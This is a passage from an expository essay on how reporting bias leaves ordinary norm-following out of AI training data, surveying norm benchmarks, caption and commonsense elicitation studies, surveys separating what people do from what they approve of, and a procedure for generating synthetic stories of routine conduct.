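*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can choose appropriate behaviour in a filmed scene. It contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about 1,077 clips from Ego4D. A model has to choose the most appropriate action and the reason for it. In one clip, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud, and the options include stepping in to help, keeping a polite distance and pulling the companion out while standing on dry ground. A language model drafted the options, and two people checked each answer.

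The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both parts right 53.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. On 200 questions whose answers five people agreed on, the best score was 64.7%. Fewer than a quarter of the models' errors came from misreading the scene, and over 70% came from poor judgment about norms. When Rezaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on new questions, its score rose from 39.8% to 49.2% if it first saw five similar cases, but only to 41.3% with random ones.

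These questions were deliberately chosen to be unrepresentative of ordinary conduct. The researchers looked for scenes in which norms conflict and removed questions that models could answer without the video. Most everyday norm-following is obvious and involves no conflict, so a model could do badly on these questions and still have learned that diners pay for their meals. American annotators provided the answers, which concern what a person should do, not what most people would do.

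In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) dispute some of EgoNormia's answers. Reviewers often found that the answers gave too little weight to safety and coordination. For a clip of somebody mowing a lawn, the EgoNormia answer was to rake up the clippings, while the NoRA annotators thought the person should keep mowing. NoRA therefore gives models no options to choose from. They have to propose actions and support them with visible facts and reasons, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how closely the result matches a human annotation. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 12 models tested, at 0.385. GPT-5.4, which followed the annotators' instructions, reached 0.553.

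A low score may reflect disagreement about the best action rather than bad judgment. Two annotators who labelled the same clips had an agreement of 0.61 on the best action and 0.81 on the range of reasonable actions. Three other people each named one action for 30 clips, and their average match with the annotations was 0.257. Models that named one action scored higher, at 0.28 to 0.39 on the full set, but Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a contest because the conditions differed. The results do suggest that the 92.4% in EgoNormia partly reflects the multiple-choice format, and that many scenes have no single right answer.

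Models may also fail to apply a norm they have learned. *NormAct* (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks in first-person scenes, each with a norm that the instructions did not mention. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, achieved the goal in 67.3% of cases but followed the norm in only 26.4%. Adding a small model that first identified the relevant norm raised the share of plans that did both from 24.2% to 46.7%.

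None of these tests requires models to estimate how many people follow a norm, and more footage may not teach them to do so. In *NormGym* (2026), a test in which models interact with other agents, the models hardly changed their guesses about local norms after seeing how the others behaved and what was punished. Training on related tasks made little difference. If the same is true of video, it would be safer to count the behaviour first and give the model the resulting rates.

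### What a camera cannot settle

Someone has to decide whether behaviour recorded on video follows a norm. In the study by Rossi and colleagues, people gave a reason for 67 of the 90 refusals, such as that they were busy or that too little was left. In the same footage, people followed the norm 79% of the time if the norm is to help when asked, and 86% of the time if it is to help or give a reason for not helping. Silence is even harder to classify. Among Murrinhpatha speakers, ignoring a request may be an accepted way to deal with persistent demands, so an act that breaks a norm in Warsaw could be proper in northern Australia.

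Video also doesn't show what people knew. Someone who ignores a request may not have heard it, and a guest who keeps their shoes on may not know that the host minds. People can follow a norm without meaning to. A shopper who walks past a tray of free samples may be obeying a sign that says one each, or may just not be hungry. This matters little for estimating how often people do something, but a model needs information about why they did it to predict what they will do elsewhere.

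The count also depends on which situations the researchers filmed. Rossi and colleagues found a request about every 1.7 minutes (roughly 35 an hour) when people were doing a task together, and every 7.7 minutes (roughly 8 an hour) when they were just talking. If tasks make up half of the footage, the average is about 22 requests an hour, but if they make up a tenth, it is about 11. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the rate in each kind of situation and weighting it by how much time people spend there, as long as someone has filmed every important kind.

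Some datasets deliberately use unrepresentative footage. *VideoNorms* (2025) tests whether models can tell if characters in American and Chinese television shows keep or break norms, and it uses humorous shows because comedy contains more violations. This gives models more violations to recognise, but the share of scenes with a violation reflects what people find funny rather than how often they break norms in everyday life.

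Privacy and consent rules limit the sample further and remove much of the evidence about how people treat each other. Wearers in Ego4D could review their footage and delete parts of it, and the researchers were meant to avoid sensitive places and activities. Faces are unblurred in only 612 of the 3,670 hours, and about a third of the footage has no sound. Amirian and colleagues removed all sound, all tasks that involved caring for somebody, and any stretch in which they detected a child or another person's face.

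The need for consent probably skews the recordings that are kept towards good behaviour. People who plan to steal are unlikely to agree to wear a camera, and those who lose their temper can delete the recording. Text has the opposite bias, since writers are more likely to report a broken norm than a kept one. If both biases hold for a particular norm, and the text and video cover the same kind of situation, the true rate of compliance should lie between the rates in the text and the video. That range would be wide for many norms, but it would at least show where a survey is most needed.

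## Asking annotators for what usually goes unsaid

Writers leave out ordinary details partly because nobody has asked about them. Under Grice's maxims, it is appropriate to state such details when a question calls for them. People seldom answer "How was dinner?" by saying that everyone paid, but they do say so when asked "Did everyone pay?" Linguists call the question that a remark answers, whether or not anyone has asked it aloud, the question under discussion. Elicitation changes that question so that annotators state what they would usually leave out.

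Kamath and colleagues apply this idea to image captions. Someone describing a photograph of a cat and a dog has no reason to write that the cat is on the left. They might do so if they knew that the photograph was meant to show off a newly adopted cat. The procedure for getting such details has five steps:

1. Name the missing information narrowly. "More detail" is too vague, while "what each customer did at the till" tells annotators what to look for.
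2. Write an instruction that asks for it, and remove any instruction that discourages it.
3. Pilot the new instruction alongside the old one on the same material, so that any change in the answers comes from the instruction.
4. Count how many answers contain the information. A keyword search is quick but counts too much ("jeans under $25" says nothing about position), so somebody has to read a sample.
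5. Check a sample against the photograph, video or record. Annotators who know what the researcher wants may supply it whether or not it is there.

A pilot with 100 answers can detect only large effects, because a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues predicted that captions would omit four kinds of information. Writers would seldom give positions ("left of") unless they had a reason to single out one object, or give exact numbers when "a group of cats" would do. They would rarely mention what is absent, or what happened before or after the picture. The researchers searched four collections of captions for keywords, then read 100 matches of each kind to estimate how many captions actually contained such information.

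| Collection | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5 (partly written by GPT-4) | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training text of Molmo (largely written by annotators) | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

This version of LAION has about two billion captions, so even 0.1% is two million examples. That was not enough for OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on LAION. The largest model chose the caption with the right position from four options 28% of the time, barely better than guessing. With negation it was right only 13% of the time, because it ignored the word "not" and chose attributes that the object did have.

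Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models, trained on 80 million to two billion captions. Larger models and more data improved counting, helped very slightly with negation, and made no difference to position or time. They extrapolated these trends and estimated that reaching human performance would take an impractical amount of computation.

Captions translated from other languages did not help either. A model trained with them did worse than its English-only counterpart on position, number and time. Its negation score rose from 11.5% to 15.5% but was still below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave out this kind of information. One small model is weak evidence for that, especially as its counting score fell from 43% to 23%, which suggests that something else had changed too.

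The finding about scale applies to models trained on captions like these. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on position, but the best reached only 65% on negation. Their developers have not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from size or better captions.

LLaVA's training text shows why the fifth step matters. GPT-4 wrote much of the text, and the instructions called for object counts and relative positions. Number words appeared in 12.4% of it, a higher share than in COCO's captions, but only about half of those uses were valid, compared with nearly all of COCO's, and many of the rest were wrong. A model that has learned from incomplete captions may make up the missing facts when asked for them.

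### One hundred photographs, four sets of instructions

The collections contain different pictures, so Kamath and colleagues ran a controlled test. They took 100 photographs from COCO and had people caption them under one of four sets of instructions. Three were the instructions used for COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (part of Molmo's training data), and the fourth was a new set that asked for all four kinds of information. Captions had to be at least eight words long, with no upper limit. The researchers paid a bonus to anyone who took longer than expected, but announced it only afterwards so that people would write as briefly as they naturally do. The table shows the share of captions that contained each kind of information.

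| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's instructions | PixMo's instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions named positions and counts, and both became more common, while references to time remained almost absent. Time and negation became common only under the new instructions, which named them. Instructions therefore mainly increase mentions of what they name, although negation rose to 12% under PixMo's, which didn't name it. The new instructions produced fewer mentions of position than LLaVA's or PixMo's, perhaps because they asked for four things at once, but with 100 captions those differences could be chance.

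Part of the rise in references to time, from 2% to 44%, came from lifting a ban, because COCO's instructions told annotators to "not describe things that might have happened in the future or past". LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions are a better comparison. They produced 0% and 1%, and Kamath and colleagues mention no such ban for either.

Asking for longer captions did not bring out everything that people usually leave unsaid. The researchers had people caption 50 of the photographs under COCO's instructions, with a minimum of 50 words. Positions appeared in 20% of these captions and numbers in 50%, about twice as often as before, but none contained negation or references to time. People used the extra length to say more of what they were already inclined to say. A developer who asks for longer accounts of a shopping trip can therefore expect more about the queue and the prices, but perhaps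 still nothing about paying.

Even with the new instructions, about half of the captions contained no negation and most didn't mention position. Asking for negation also doesn't tell annotators which of the countless absent things to mention. Instructions about norms can be more specific, such as asking whether anyone left without paying. Annotators would then record that nobody did, which they would seldom mention if asked only for an open description.

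### Does the extra information improve a model?

Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set with their instructions, so they tested the idea indirectly. They fine-tuned a version of LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, to match the share in captions written under their new instructions. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on as many of LLaVA's usual examples, about 7% of which involved counting.

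| Model | Score on counting |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned on the usual examples | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned on examples with more counting | 54.4% |

The control shows that extra training alone explains little of the gain. But the remaining 3.7 points amount to about 19 of the 507 test pictures, so they could be due to chance.

The counting examples also came from TallyQA, an existing set of questions about numbers of objects, rather than from the new captions. The researchers chose 1,000 examples for each number from two to ten, the range used in the test. Most of the counts in the captions people wrote were "two", so training on them might teach a model much less about telling seven from eight. Nobody has tested whether the elicited captions improve a model's grasp of negation or time.

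### Asking what comes before and after

Researchers had already used elicitation to collect ordinary knowledge about events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, chose to ask people instead of extracting facts from text because of reporting bias. They collected 24,313 short events from stories, books, blogs and a list of idioms, and replaced the people in them with labels such as PersonX. Online workers then answered questions about each event. For "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the questions included:

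- "Does PersonX typically need to do anything before this event?"
- "What does PersonX likely want to do next after this event?"
- Does the event affect anyone else, and if so, what are they likely to want to do next?

The words "typically" and "likely" in the questions make the obvious answer the correct one. Workers were first asked whether a question applied at all, which kept them from inventing an effect where there was none. The nine kinds of question covered causes, effects, feelings and how others would see PersonX. Up to three workers answered each question, giving up to four answers apiece. This produced 877,108 distinct statements, for example that someone who makes a friend's coffee first needs to put coffee in the filter.

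In a check on 100 events, other workers judged 86% of the answers valid. The share was highest for answers about how PersonX would feel (95%) and lowest for answers about how others would see PersonX (78%). Sap and colleagues then trained small neural networks to answer the same questions about new events. Judges accepted 48% of the best network's answers.

In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) expanded ATOMIC to 1.33 million statements. One new question was what might prevent an event, and the answers include that an allergy could stop somebody from adopting a cat. The researchers also compared the original ATOMIC with TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from websites. Workers accepted 88.5% of ATOMIC's statements and 41.7% of those from TransOMCS. This gap does not measure reporting bias alone, because errors by the extraction program probably account for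 some of it.

The expanded collection also helped language models at the time. A model trained on it gave acceptable answers about 12 percentage points more often than GPT-3, which was over 400 times larger but saw only a few examples. The evidence supports the claim that collections like ATOMIC taught models to give plausible answers, which is narrower than Kamath and colleagues' claim that they overcame reporting bias in text. Chi and colleagues found low agreement between people and recent models, which shows that judging how likely an everyday event is remains a problem.

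### Asking for the steps of a routine

Researchers can also ask annotators for whole routines. In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments* (2010), Regneri, Koller and Pinkal noted that text rarely spells out activities such as shopping because everyone knows how they go. They chose 22 activities and asked 25 people to list the typical events of each, in order and as brief notes. Each list had to contain 5 to 16 events. People could skip an activity if they gave a reason, usually that they didn't know how it worked. The researchers collected 493 lists, averaging nine events each, and discarded 15% of the lists for poor English or for not following the instructions.

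The wording varied so much that 93% of the event descriptions appeared only once. Regneri and colleagues used a method that biologists use to compare DNA to find descriptions that meant the same thing. It lines up the lists, assigning a low penalty for matching phrases with similar meanings and a fixed penalty for leaving a gap. The arrangement with the lowest total penalty puts "pay at counter" next to "pay the bill" while preserving the order of each list. The program used this alignment to chart which events come before which, and it did better than two simpler methods.

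*Aligning Script Events with Narrative Texts* (2017) later showed that models trained on a small number of such lists could recognise the steps in stories, again beating simpler methods. A companion collection, *InScript* (2017), contains stories about particular occasions instead of general lists. Unlike people asked to list typical steps, people asked for a story have a reason to pick an eventful occasion.

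### What people skip even when asked

In four of the lists for eating at a fast-food restaurant, annotators included some obvious steps and left out others. All four lists include paying, three include eating, and only one includes leaving. The list that omits eating uses three steps for a credit card and a receipt, and ends when the customer collects a drink. It had reached the limit of 16 steps, so the limit may have caused the omission. A pilot study should check for lists that end at the step limit.

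Only one list includes clearing the tray. Perhaps a quarter of customers clear their trays, or perhaps nearly all do but few annotators think to mention it. This is the same identification problem that arises with writers. Steps that almost everyone takes, such as eating, could give a rough idea of how often annotators forget to list things, but they may forget the tray more easily than the food. An annotator may also list clearing the tray because customers ought to do it, and this confusion between what people do and what they should do needs separate treatment.

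ATOMIC doesn't record frequencies either, because it lists each distinct answer once, however many workers gave it. Hwang and colleagues had workers rate statements on a scale that distinguished "always or often" from "sometimes or likely", but the published accuracy figures combine the two as "accept". A statement that a customer pays could therefore count the same as a statement that a customer complains. Reporting the ratings separately would require no further annotation. To estimate how often something happens, it is better to ask annotators about their own experience, for instance after how many of their last ten fast-food meals they cleared the tray. Such answers still need checking against observation where possible.

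The choice of events reintroduces some reporting bias. ATOMIC's annotators were asked to describe what is ordinary, but the events they were asked about came from text. Chi and colleagues found that highly unusual events, such as one person murdering another, are quite common in ATOMIC. The answers may accurately describe what usually precedes a murder, but a model trained on all of them would still be trained on far too many examples involving murder. A developer can avoid this by taking the events from a time-use survey.

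The answers also depend on who gives them. Chi and colleagues recruited only people in the United States because ATOMIC mentions Thanksgiving and the American hardware chain Home Depot. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) tried to extend ATOMIC to cover cultural differences. Quality checks can narrow the group further. Hwang and colleagues admitted raters who gave acceptable answers to six test questions, or five if they could justify their other answer. This screens out careless workers, but it could also exclude people whose idea of normal differs from the researchers'. Regneri and colleagues included weddings because they expected cultural differences, then discarded lists in broken English, which may have removed some of those differences.

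### Language models as the annotators

A language model can answer the same questions far more cheaply. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 numbered examples of events and their prerequisites, such as putting on running shoes before going jogging, and had it continue the pattern. GPT-3 first wrote 165,000 events and then 6.46 million statements about them, for about $6,000. The researchers estimated that the 609,000 comparable statements in the human collection had cost $40,000. A second model, trained on people's judgments, filtered out statements that looked wrong. West and colleagues report that the filtered collection was more accurate than the human one.

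GPT-3's output was also narrower in places. For how PersonX would feel, GPT-3 produced over a million statements with only about 2,000 different answers, whereas people had produced 62,000 statements with about 12,000 different answers. Some of the events seem to come from fiction, such as West and colleagues' example of somebody who steals his grandfather's sword. Having more statements did not make up for such weaknesses in a later test. *CAR* (2023) found that models trained only on GPT-3's statements did no better at answering common-sense questions than models trained on the human ones, even after strict filtering.

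In a more recent test, Chi and colleagues gave GPT-4o everyday events and asked for follow-ups so expected that mentioning them would feel "obvious and redundant". One example in the prompt was that a person buying candy pays the cashier. GPT-4o wrote 19,827 follow-ups, then answered 27 true-or-false questions about each to remove those that were badly worded, too unlikely or true by definition, leaving 4,155. For each of these, GPT-4o also wrote a less typical alternative, which a researcher checked and corrected.

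People then rated how likely the events were. In 80% of 2,330 pairs, they gave the typical event a higher average rating than the alternative. Most raters called the typical event likely and the alternative unlikely in only 36% of pairs. A pair could fail this stricter test because the alternative was fairly common too, so the 36% doesn't measure how many answers were good. Still, 17 of 24 pairs that other researchers had written by hand passed the stricter test. GPT-4o could usually tell which of two events was more ordinary, but its labels of "typical" and "atypical" were not reliable.

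Using models to rate the answers as well would add another problem, because they can rate the same event inconsistently. Chi and colleagues asked models to rate the same events twice, once in general terms and once about a named person in a short conversation. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning gave matching ratings for more than 80% of typical events and more than 80% of atypical ones.

Models' success as annotators is limited evidence that they can write ordinary facts well. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) points out that most studies of that success had models assign labels, not write text. Models also do not always follow instructions. In *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025), a model prompted to be concise used ATOMIC's categories to add unstated knowledge to conversations, but its replies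 were 35% longer than the originals. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) checked a model-written dataset for quality and diversity but left social bias to future work.

Models may be more useful as assistants to human annotators. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted details of events from news stories. Experts accepted 60% of its suggestions and finished that part of the work in 25% less time. For ordinary conduct, a model could draft a long list of steps that people might forget, such as clearing the tray, and people could then report how often they take each one. A model can't report these frequencies from its own experience, so any it gave would be further estimates that need calibration.

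## Separating what people do from what they approve of

People often use "normal" to mean a mix of the average and the ideal, so asking annotators whether it is normal to clear the tray after a fast-food meal doesn't show whether most customers do it or only ought to.

### What people mean by "normal"

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 online workers about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Each worker answered only one kind of question: what the average is, what a normal amount is, or what the ideal would be. The table shows some of the mean answers.

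| Quantity | Average | Normal | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.4 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Lies told a week | 24.3 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Students who cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 16.0% | 3.5% |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.8 | 18.5 | 4.0 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Anyone who used the "normal" figure for cheating as a frequency would understate the odds by a factor of 2.8, compared with the workers' own estimate of the average. Text probably over-reports cheating, so the errors would cancel only by chance in a dataset that mixed the two sources.

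No fixed adjustment recovers the average from what people call normal. For the other six quantities, including doctors' lateness, the normal amount lay outside the range between average and ideal. This happened again for three of those six in a larger replication that Bear and Knobe describe, so some other factor seems to affect what people call normal. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the study can't show how often the mixture of the two matters in everyday questions.

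Group averages could also have a simpler explanation. If half of the workers took "normal" to mean average and half took it to mean ideal, the mean would fall between the two even though no worker had mixed them. Wysocki (2024), in *Normality*, found that people's judgments of how normal something is depend on both how good and how frequent it is, but warned that such results may not hold for every individual.

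In another experiment, Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 examples of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. Some then used a slider to show a normal length for the tool, and others used it to show an average length. The "normal" lengths shifted towards both the true average and the best length for hunting, and 47% of individual answers fell between the two, compared with the 33% that Bear and Knobe expected by chance. The "average" lengths did not shift towards the best length. People can therefore leave the ideal out of their answer when asked for the average.

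As with language models, asking people for a number is safer than asking for a description such as "a lot". Bear and Knobe estimated that people start to call an amount of television large at 3.8 hours a day, slightly less than the amount people believe is average. The ideal amount still affected these judgments, though much less than it affected judgments of what is "normal".

Language models may lean the same way. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked a model for the average, the ideal and a sample value of 36 quantities. For 24 of them, the sample was on the same side of the model's average as the ideal, compared with 18 expected by chance. A developer who wants a frequency from a model should therefore ask for the average or the share of people, not a typical example.

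### Four questions about a shopping trolley

The remedy is to ask separately about what people do and what they approve of, and to ask each question about the respondent and about other people. This gives four questions about any situation. Suppose a shopper has just loaded the car outside a supermarket that takes no deposit for its trolleys. The figures below are invented.

| Question | Answer | What it measures |
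|---|---|---|
| What would you do? | 90% would return the trolley | Intended conduct |
| What share of people return it? | 55%, on average | Beliefs about the descriptive norm |
| What should one do? | 95% say return it | The injunctive norm |
| What share of people think one should return it? | 75%, on average | Beliefs about the injunctive norm |

Suppose somebody then watches the car park and finds that 70% of shoppers return their trolleys. None of the four answers matches that figure. The 90% is too high because people like to think well of themselves and may forget the times they left a trolley out. Asking what they did last time would probably bring it down. The 55% is too low, perhaps because people notice an abandoned trolley blocking a parking space more than a returned one in the row. People's impressions can therefore have a bias much like the one in text, even if they have never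 read about trolleys.

The four answers suit different purposes. A system that advises shoppers needs the 95% figure, and one that predicts how many trolleys staff will have to collect needs the observed 70%. The 75% figure may be best for predicting whether a shopper will feel embarrassed about leaving a trolley, since embarrassment depends on what the shopper thinks others think. Asking "Is it normal to return your trolley?" could produce almost any of these figures.

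The situation has to be the same in all four questions. If it is raining and the shopper has a small child in the car, far fewer people may return the trolley, while nearly as many may say that one should. Litter on the floor similarly changed how people behaved in the hospital garage that Cialdini and colleagues studied. The questions should also name the population, such as "shoppers at this supermarket", because "people" could mean anyone from the neighbours to the whole country.

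Researchers have to decide whether to ask the same people all four questions. Doing so shows how far each person's conduct departs from their principles, but someone who has just said that everyone should return trolleys may be reluctant to admit leaving one. Giving each question to a different group, as Bear and Knobe did, avoids this problem but shows only the differences between groups. A compromise is to ask everyone all the questions in random order and compare each person's answer to the first question they saw.

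### Paying people to match one another

The fourth question is hard to answer honestly, because people may just repeat their own opinion. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, dealt with this by paying for agreement. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe a situation and list every action open to the person in it.
2. Have respondents rate each action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate.
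3. Reward respondents for giving the same rating as other respondents, whatever they think themselves.

This is a coordination game, in which people do best by matching each other's choices. The payment for matching is the same whichever rating they choose, so respondents need shared knowledge to guide them. Krupka and Weber argue that a norm everyone recognises provides that knowledge. A respondent who sees nothing wrong with abandoning a trolley, but knows that most people disapprove, earns more by rating it inappropriate.

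The average ratings give every action a score between −1 and 1, so the method can show degrees of disapproval. Shoppers might, for example, give 0.9 to returning the trolley, −0.3 to leaving it on the kerb and −0.7 to leaving it in a parking space. Krupka and Weber then used such scores to predict behaviour with a simple formula:

value of an action = value of the money it brings + γ × appropriateness score

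Here γ is how much a person cares about acting appropriately. They tested the formula on variants of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with another. One group rated the possible divisions and a different group made the decisions. Small changes to the setup altered both the ratings and the decisions, and the changes in one were consistent with the changes in the other. Across the experiments, people behaved as if they would give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

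The formula also shows why approval doesn't determine frequency. In the trolley example, returning the trolley scores 1.6 points more than leaving it in a parking space. If every shopper would pay 40 cents to avoid the walk, those with γ above 0.25 will return the trolley. If the shop moves the trolley rack twice as far away, γ has to be above 0.5. Fewer people may then return their trolleys, even though the ratings have not changed. Counting returned trolleys would be easier than working out the rate from the ratings, which would require knowing how γ varies between shoppers and how much they would pay to avoid the walk.

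The ratings seem to depend little on who gives them. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) found that people in the role of the giver, the receiver and an uninvolved third party produced similar norms for the dictator game. However, the method rewards agreement, not accuracy. If everybody wrongly believes that others tolerate abandoned trolleys, they will all earn the reward for saying so. The method therefore measures the norm people think they share, which may differ from what they privately approve of.

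### When people misjudge each other

Such shared mistakes do occur. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), a study of social reasoning in language models, cites classic papers on two kinds of misjudgment. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately hold one view but wrongly believe that most others hold another. The 1993 paper on it found that students believed others were more comfortable with campus drinking than they were themselves. Asking students about their peers would therefore have made drinking look more accepted than it was.

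The other is the false consensus effect, described in a 1977 paper, in which people overestimate how many others share their choices and opinions. It is easy to check for in the four-question design. If shoppers who return their trolleys guess that 65% of people do the same, and shoppers who leave theirs guess that only 35% of people return them, at least one group must be wrong. The overall average then depends on how many of each group took part.

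People can also misjudge frequency by a large factor, as Atari and colleagues found when they compared recordings with Americans' impressions of how often people talk about morality. Reported frequencies therefore need checking against observation, such as the video counts of how often people grant small requests. Experience sampling is a useful intermediate step, but it still depends on what people notice and admit.

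Researchers can count a few behaviours that are easy to see, such as returning trolleys, holding doors and queuing, and use the counts to calibrate people's estimates of how common other behaviours are. Acts that people hide, such as cheating on taxes, need a separate check, because people's errors about visible acts may be a poor guide to their errors about hidden ones.

### What the norm datasets record

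Developers who want to teach a model about norms often start with an existing dataset. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, collected 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Online workers read one-sentence descriptions of 104,000 situations and wrote between one and five rules for each, as if explaining the basics of good conduct to a five-year-old. Workers then labelled the rules, answering questions that included:

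- How good or bad does the rule say the action is?
- What portion of people probably agree?
- How legal is the action where you live?
- How much cultural pressure do you, or those you know, feel about it?

The question about agreement is close to the fourth question about the trolley, and its five answers range from almost no one to more than 90% of people. No question covers how often people do the action, so the dataset could show that nearly everyone considers running a blender at 5 a.m. rude, but not whether one household in ten or one in ten thousand does it. Forbes and colleagues say cultural pressure corresponds to descriptive norms. In the terms used here, though, it is closer to an injunctive norm, since people can feel strong pressure to do something that few of them do. The scale for good and bad is similarly ambiguous, because its middle option, "expected/OK", covers whatever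 is normal or generally expected by society.

The situations are also far from a representative sample of daily life. About 71% came from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one for disputes, and from the advice column Dear Abby. The rest came from short stories about everyday events. Counting the situations would therefore measure what people ask strangers about.

The answers came from 137 workers, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. Rules have an average of 1.25 sets of labels each, so most rest on one person's judgment, but 50 workers labeled each of 400 rules. Women, city dwellers and people from more Democratic states tended to estimate slightly higher agreement. The differing estimates can't all be right unless the groups had different "people" in mind. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) notes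 that the public version of the dataset leaves out the workers' demographics, which its researchers had to get from the dataset's creators. No one can check for such differences with the public version alone.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built *NormBank* to describe what people do instead of judging it. They started from behaviours in 129 settings, such as cafes and hospitals, and asked workers in the United States to invent circumstances in which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. For instance, drinking coffee in a cafe is expected of a customer but not of a barista at work. The resulting 155,000 norms show how a small change of role or place can reverse a judgment, which Social Chemistry 101 captures less directly.

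But the labels merge what people do with what they approve of. "Expected" means "required by duty or anticipated with high probability", and "unexpected" covers both forbidden acts and merely improbable ones. Returning a trolley could count as expected because it is a duty, even in a car park where most shoppers leave theirs. Breaking a speed limit that nearly everyone ignores would fit both "expected" and "unexpected". Nobody can tell from the label which meaning the worker had in mind.

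The number of norms with each label doesn't measure how often that label applies in real life either, because workers had to think of circumstances for all three labels and earned a bonus for adding detail. Other people judged only 55% of a sample of the situations fully correct, partly because they knew different customs. For example, one worker wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal at the Cambodian New Year, but another, who didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. GPT-3 scored 61% on the same measure, a difference Ziems and colleagues attribute partly to its more conventional examples.

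NormBank can still help a model judge conduct in context. An early language model scored 71% on a test of moral dilemmas when it was trained on NormBank first, up from 64% without it. Neither dataset can replace a survey or a count for estimating base rates.

### Asking people in 90 societies

Cross-cultural surveys can reach many more kinds of people. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate the appropriateness of 15 behaviours in ten situations, such as singing on a bus or flirting at a funeral. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale. A smaller number also rated how common each combination is on a separate scale, so the survey measures approval and perceived frequency separately.

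Approval depended more on the situation than on the society. According to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), people all over the world consider it inappropriate to wear headphones at a funeral but fine on the street. Norms also changed little over time. In 22 societies with ratings from about 20 years earlier, the largest average change among 12 behaviours was for crying, which became more acceptable by 0.56 points. Approval data from one country may therefore transfer to others better than expected, at least for everyday behaviours like these.

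Across the 150 combinations, appropriateness and commonness had a correlation of 0.84. Approval is a fairly good guide to which behaviours people think are common, but it leaves about 29% of the variation unexplained, and the correlation doesn't show what percentage of people do each one. Part of the correlation may also come from how raters make their judgements. Eriksson and colleagues point out that norms affect what people do, but that people also tend to infer that whatever is common is right. Asking about frequency and approval separately reduces the confusion between them but may not remove it.

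The sample is also limited, because Eriksson and colleagues recruited whoever was convenient in each society. At least 55% of participants were students, and the average age was 27. On values such as the acceptance of divorce, the differences between societies broadly matched those in representative surveys (correlation 0.72). This is better evidence for comparisons of approval between societies than for the exact level of approval in any one of them.

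The survey collected about 5,560 ratings of appropriateness for each combination but only 377 of commonness, or roughly four per society. The commonness ratings are enough for a worldwide average of what people believe, but not for estimating how common singing on a bus is in Ghana or Japan. That would require asking many more people in each country or observing bus passengers directly.

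## Generating stories of routine norm-following

A developer who knows roughly how often people follow a norm can have a language model write stories about the many cases that nobody mentioned, such as diners paying for their meals. The developer then mixes these stories into the training text.

### From a list of situations to a corpus

1. List the situations from an outside source. A generator left to choose would favor situations that people like to write about. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a list of 555, which pairs 37 behaviours, such as laughing, with 15 settings, such as a job interview. For other countries, a developer could use the situations in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*.
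2. Set the share of people who keep each norm, using a count or a survey of conduct. Decide before generating each text whether anybody in it breaks the norm.
3. Draw the people, places and genres at random from long lists, and include emails, diaries and reviews as well as stories. If people paid their bills only in neat little stories and dodged them only in forum posts, a model could learn a separate rate for each genre.
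4. Generate the text, with people keeping the norm in passing. "Dana paid and ran for the bus" is better than "Dana made sure to pay", which suggests, like Grice's remark about the banker, that she might not have.
5. Have a second model read each text and report who kept or broke the norm, then discard texts that don't match the plan.
6. Remove near-duplicates.
7. Read a random sample by hand. If 300 texts contain no unplanned violation, the true rate is probably below 1%.
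8. Mix the result with other text.

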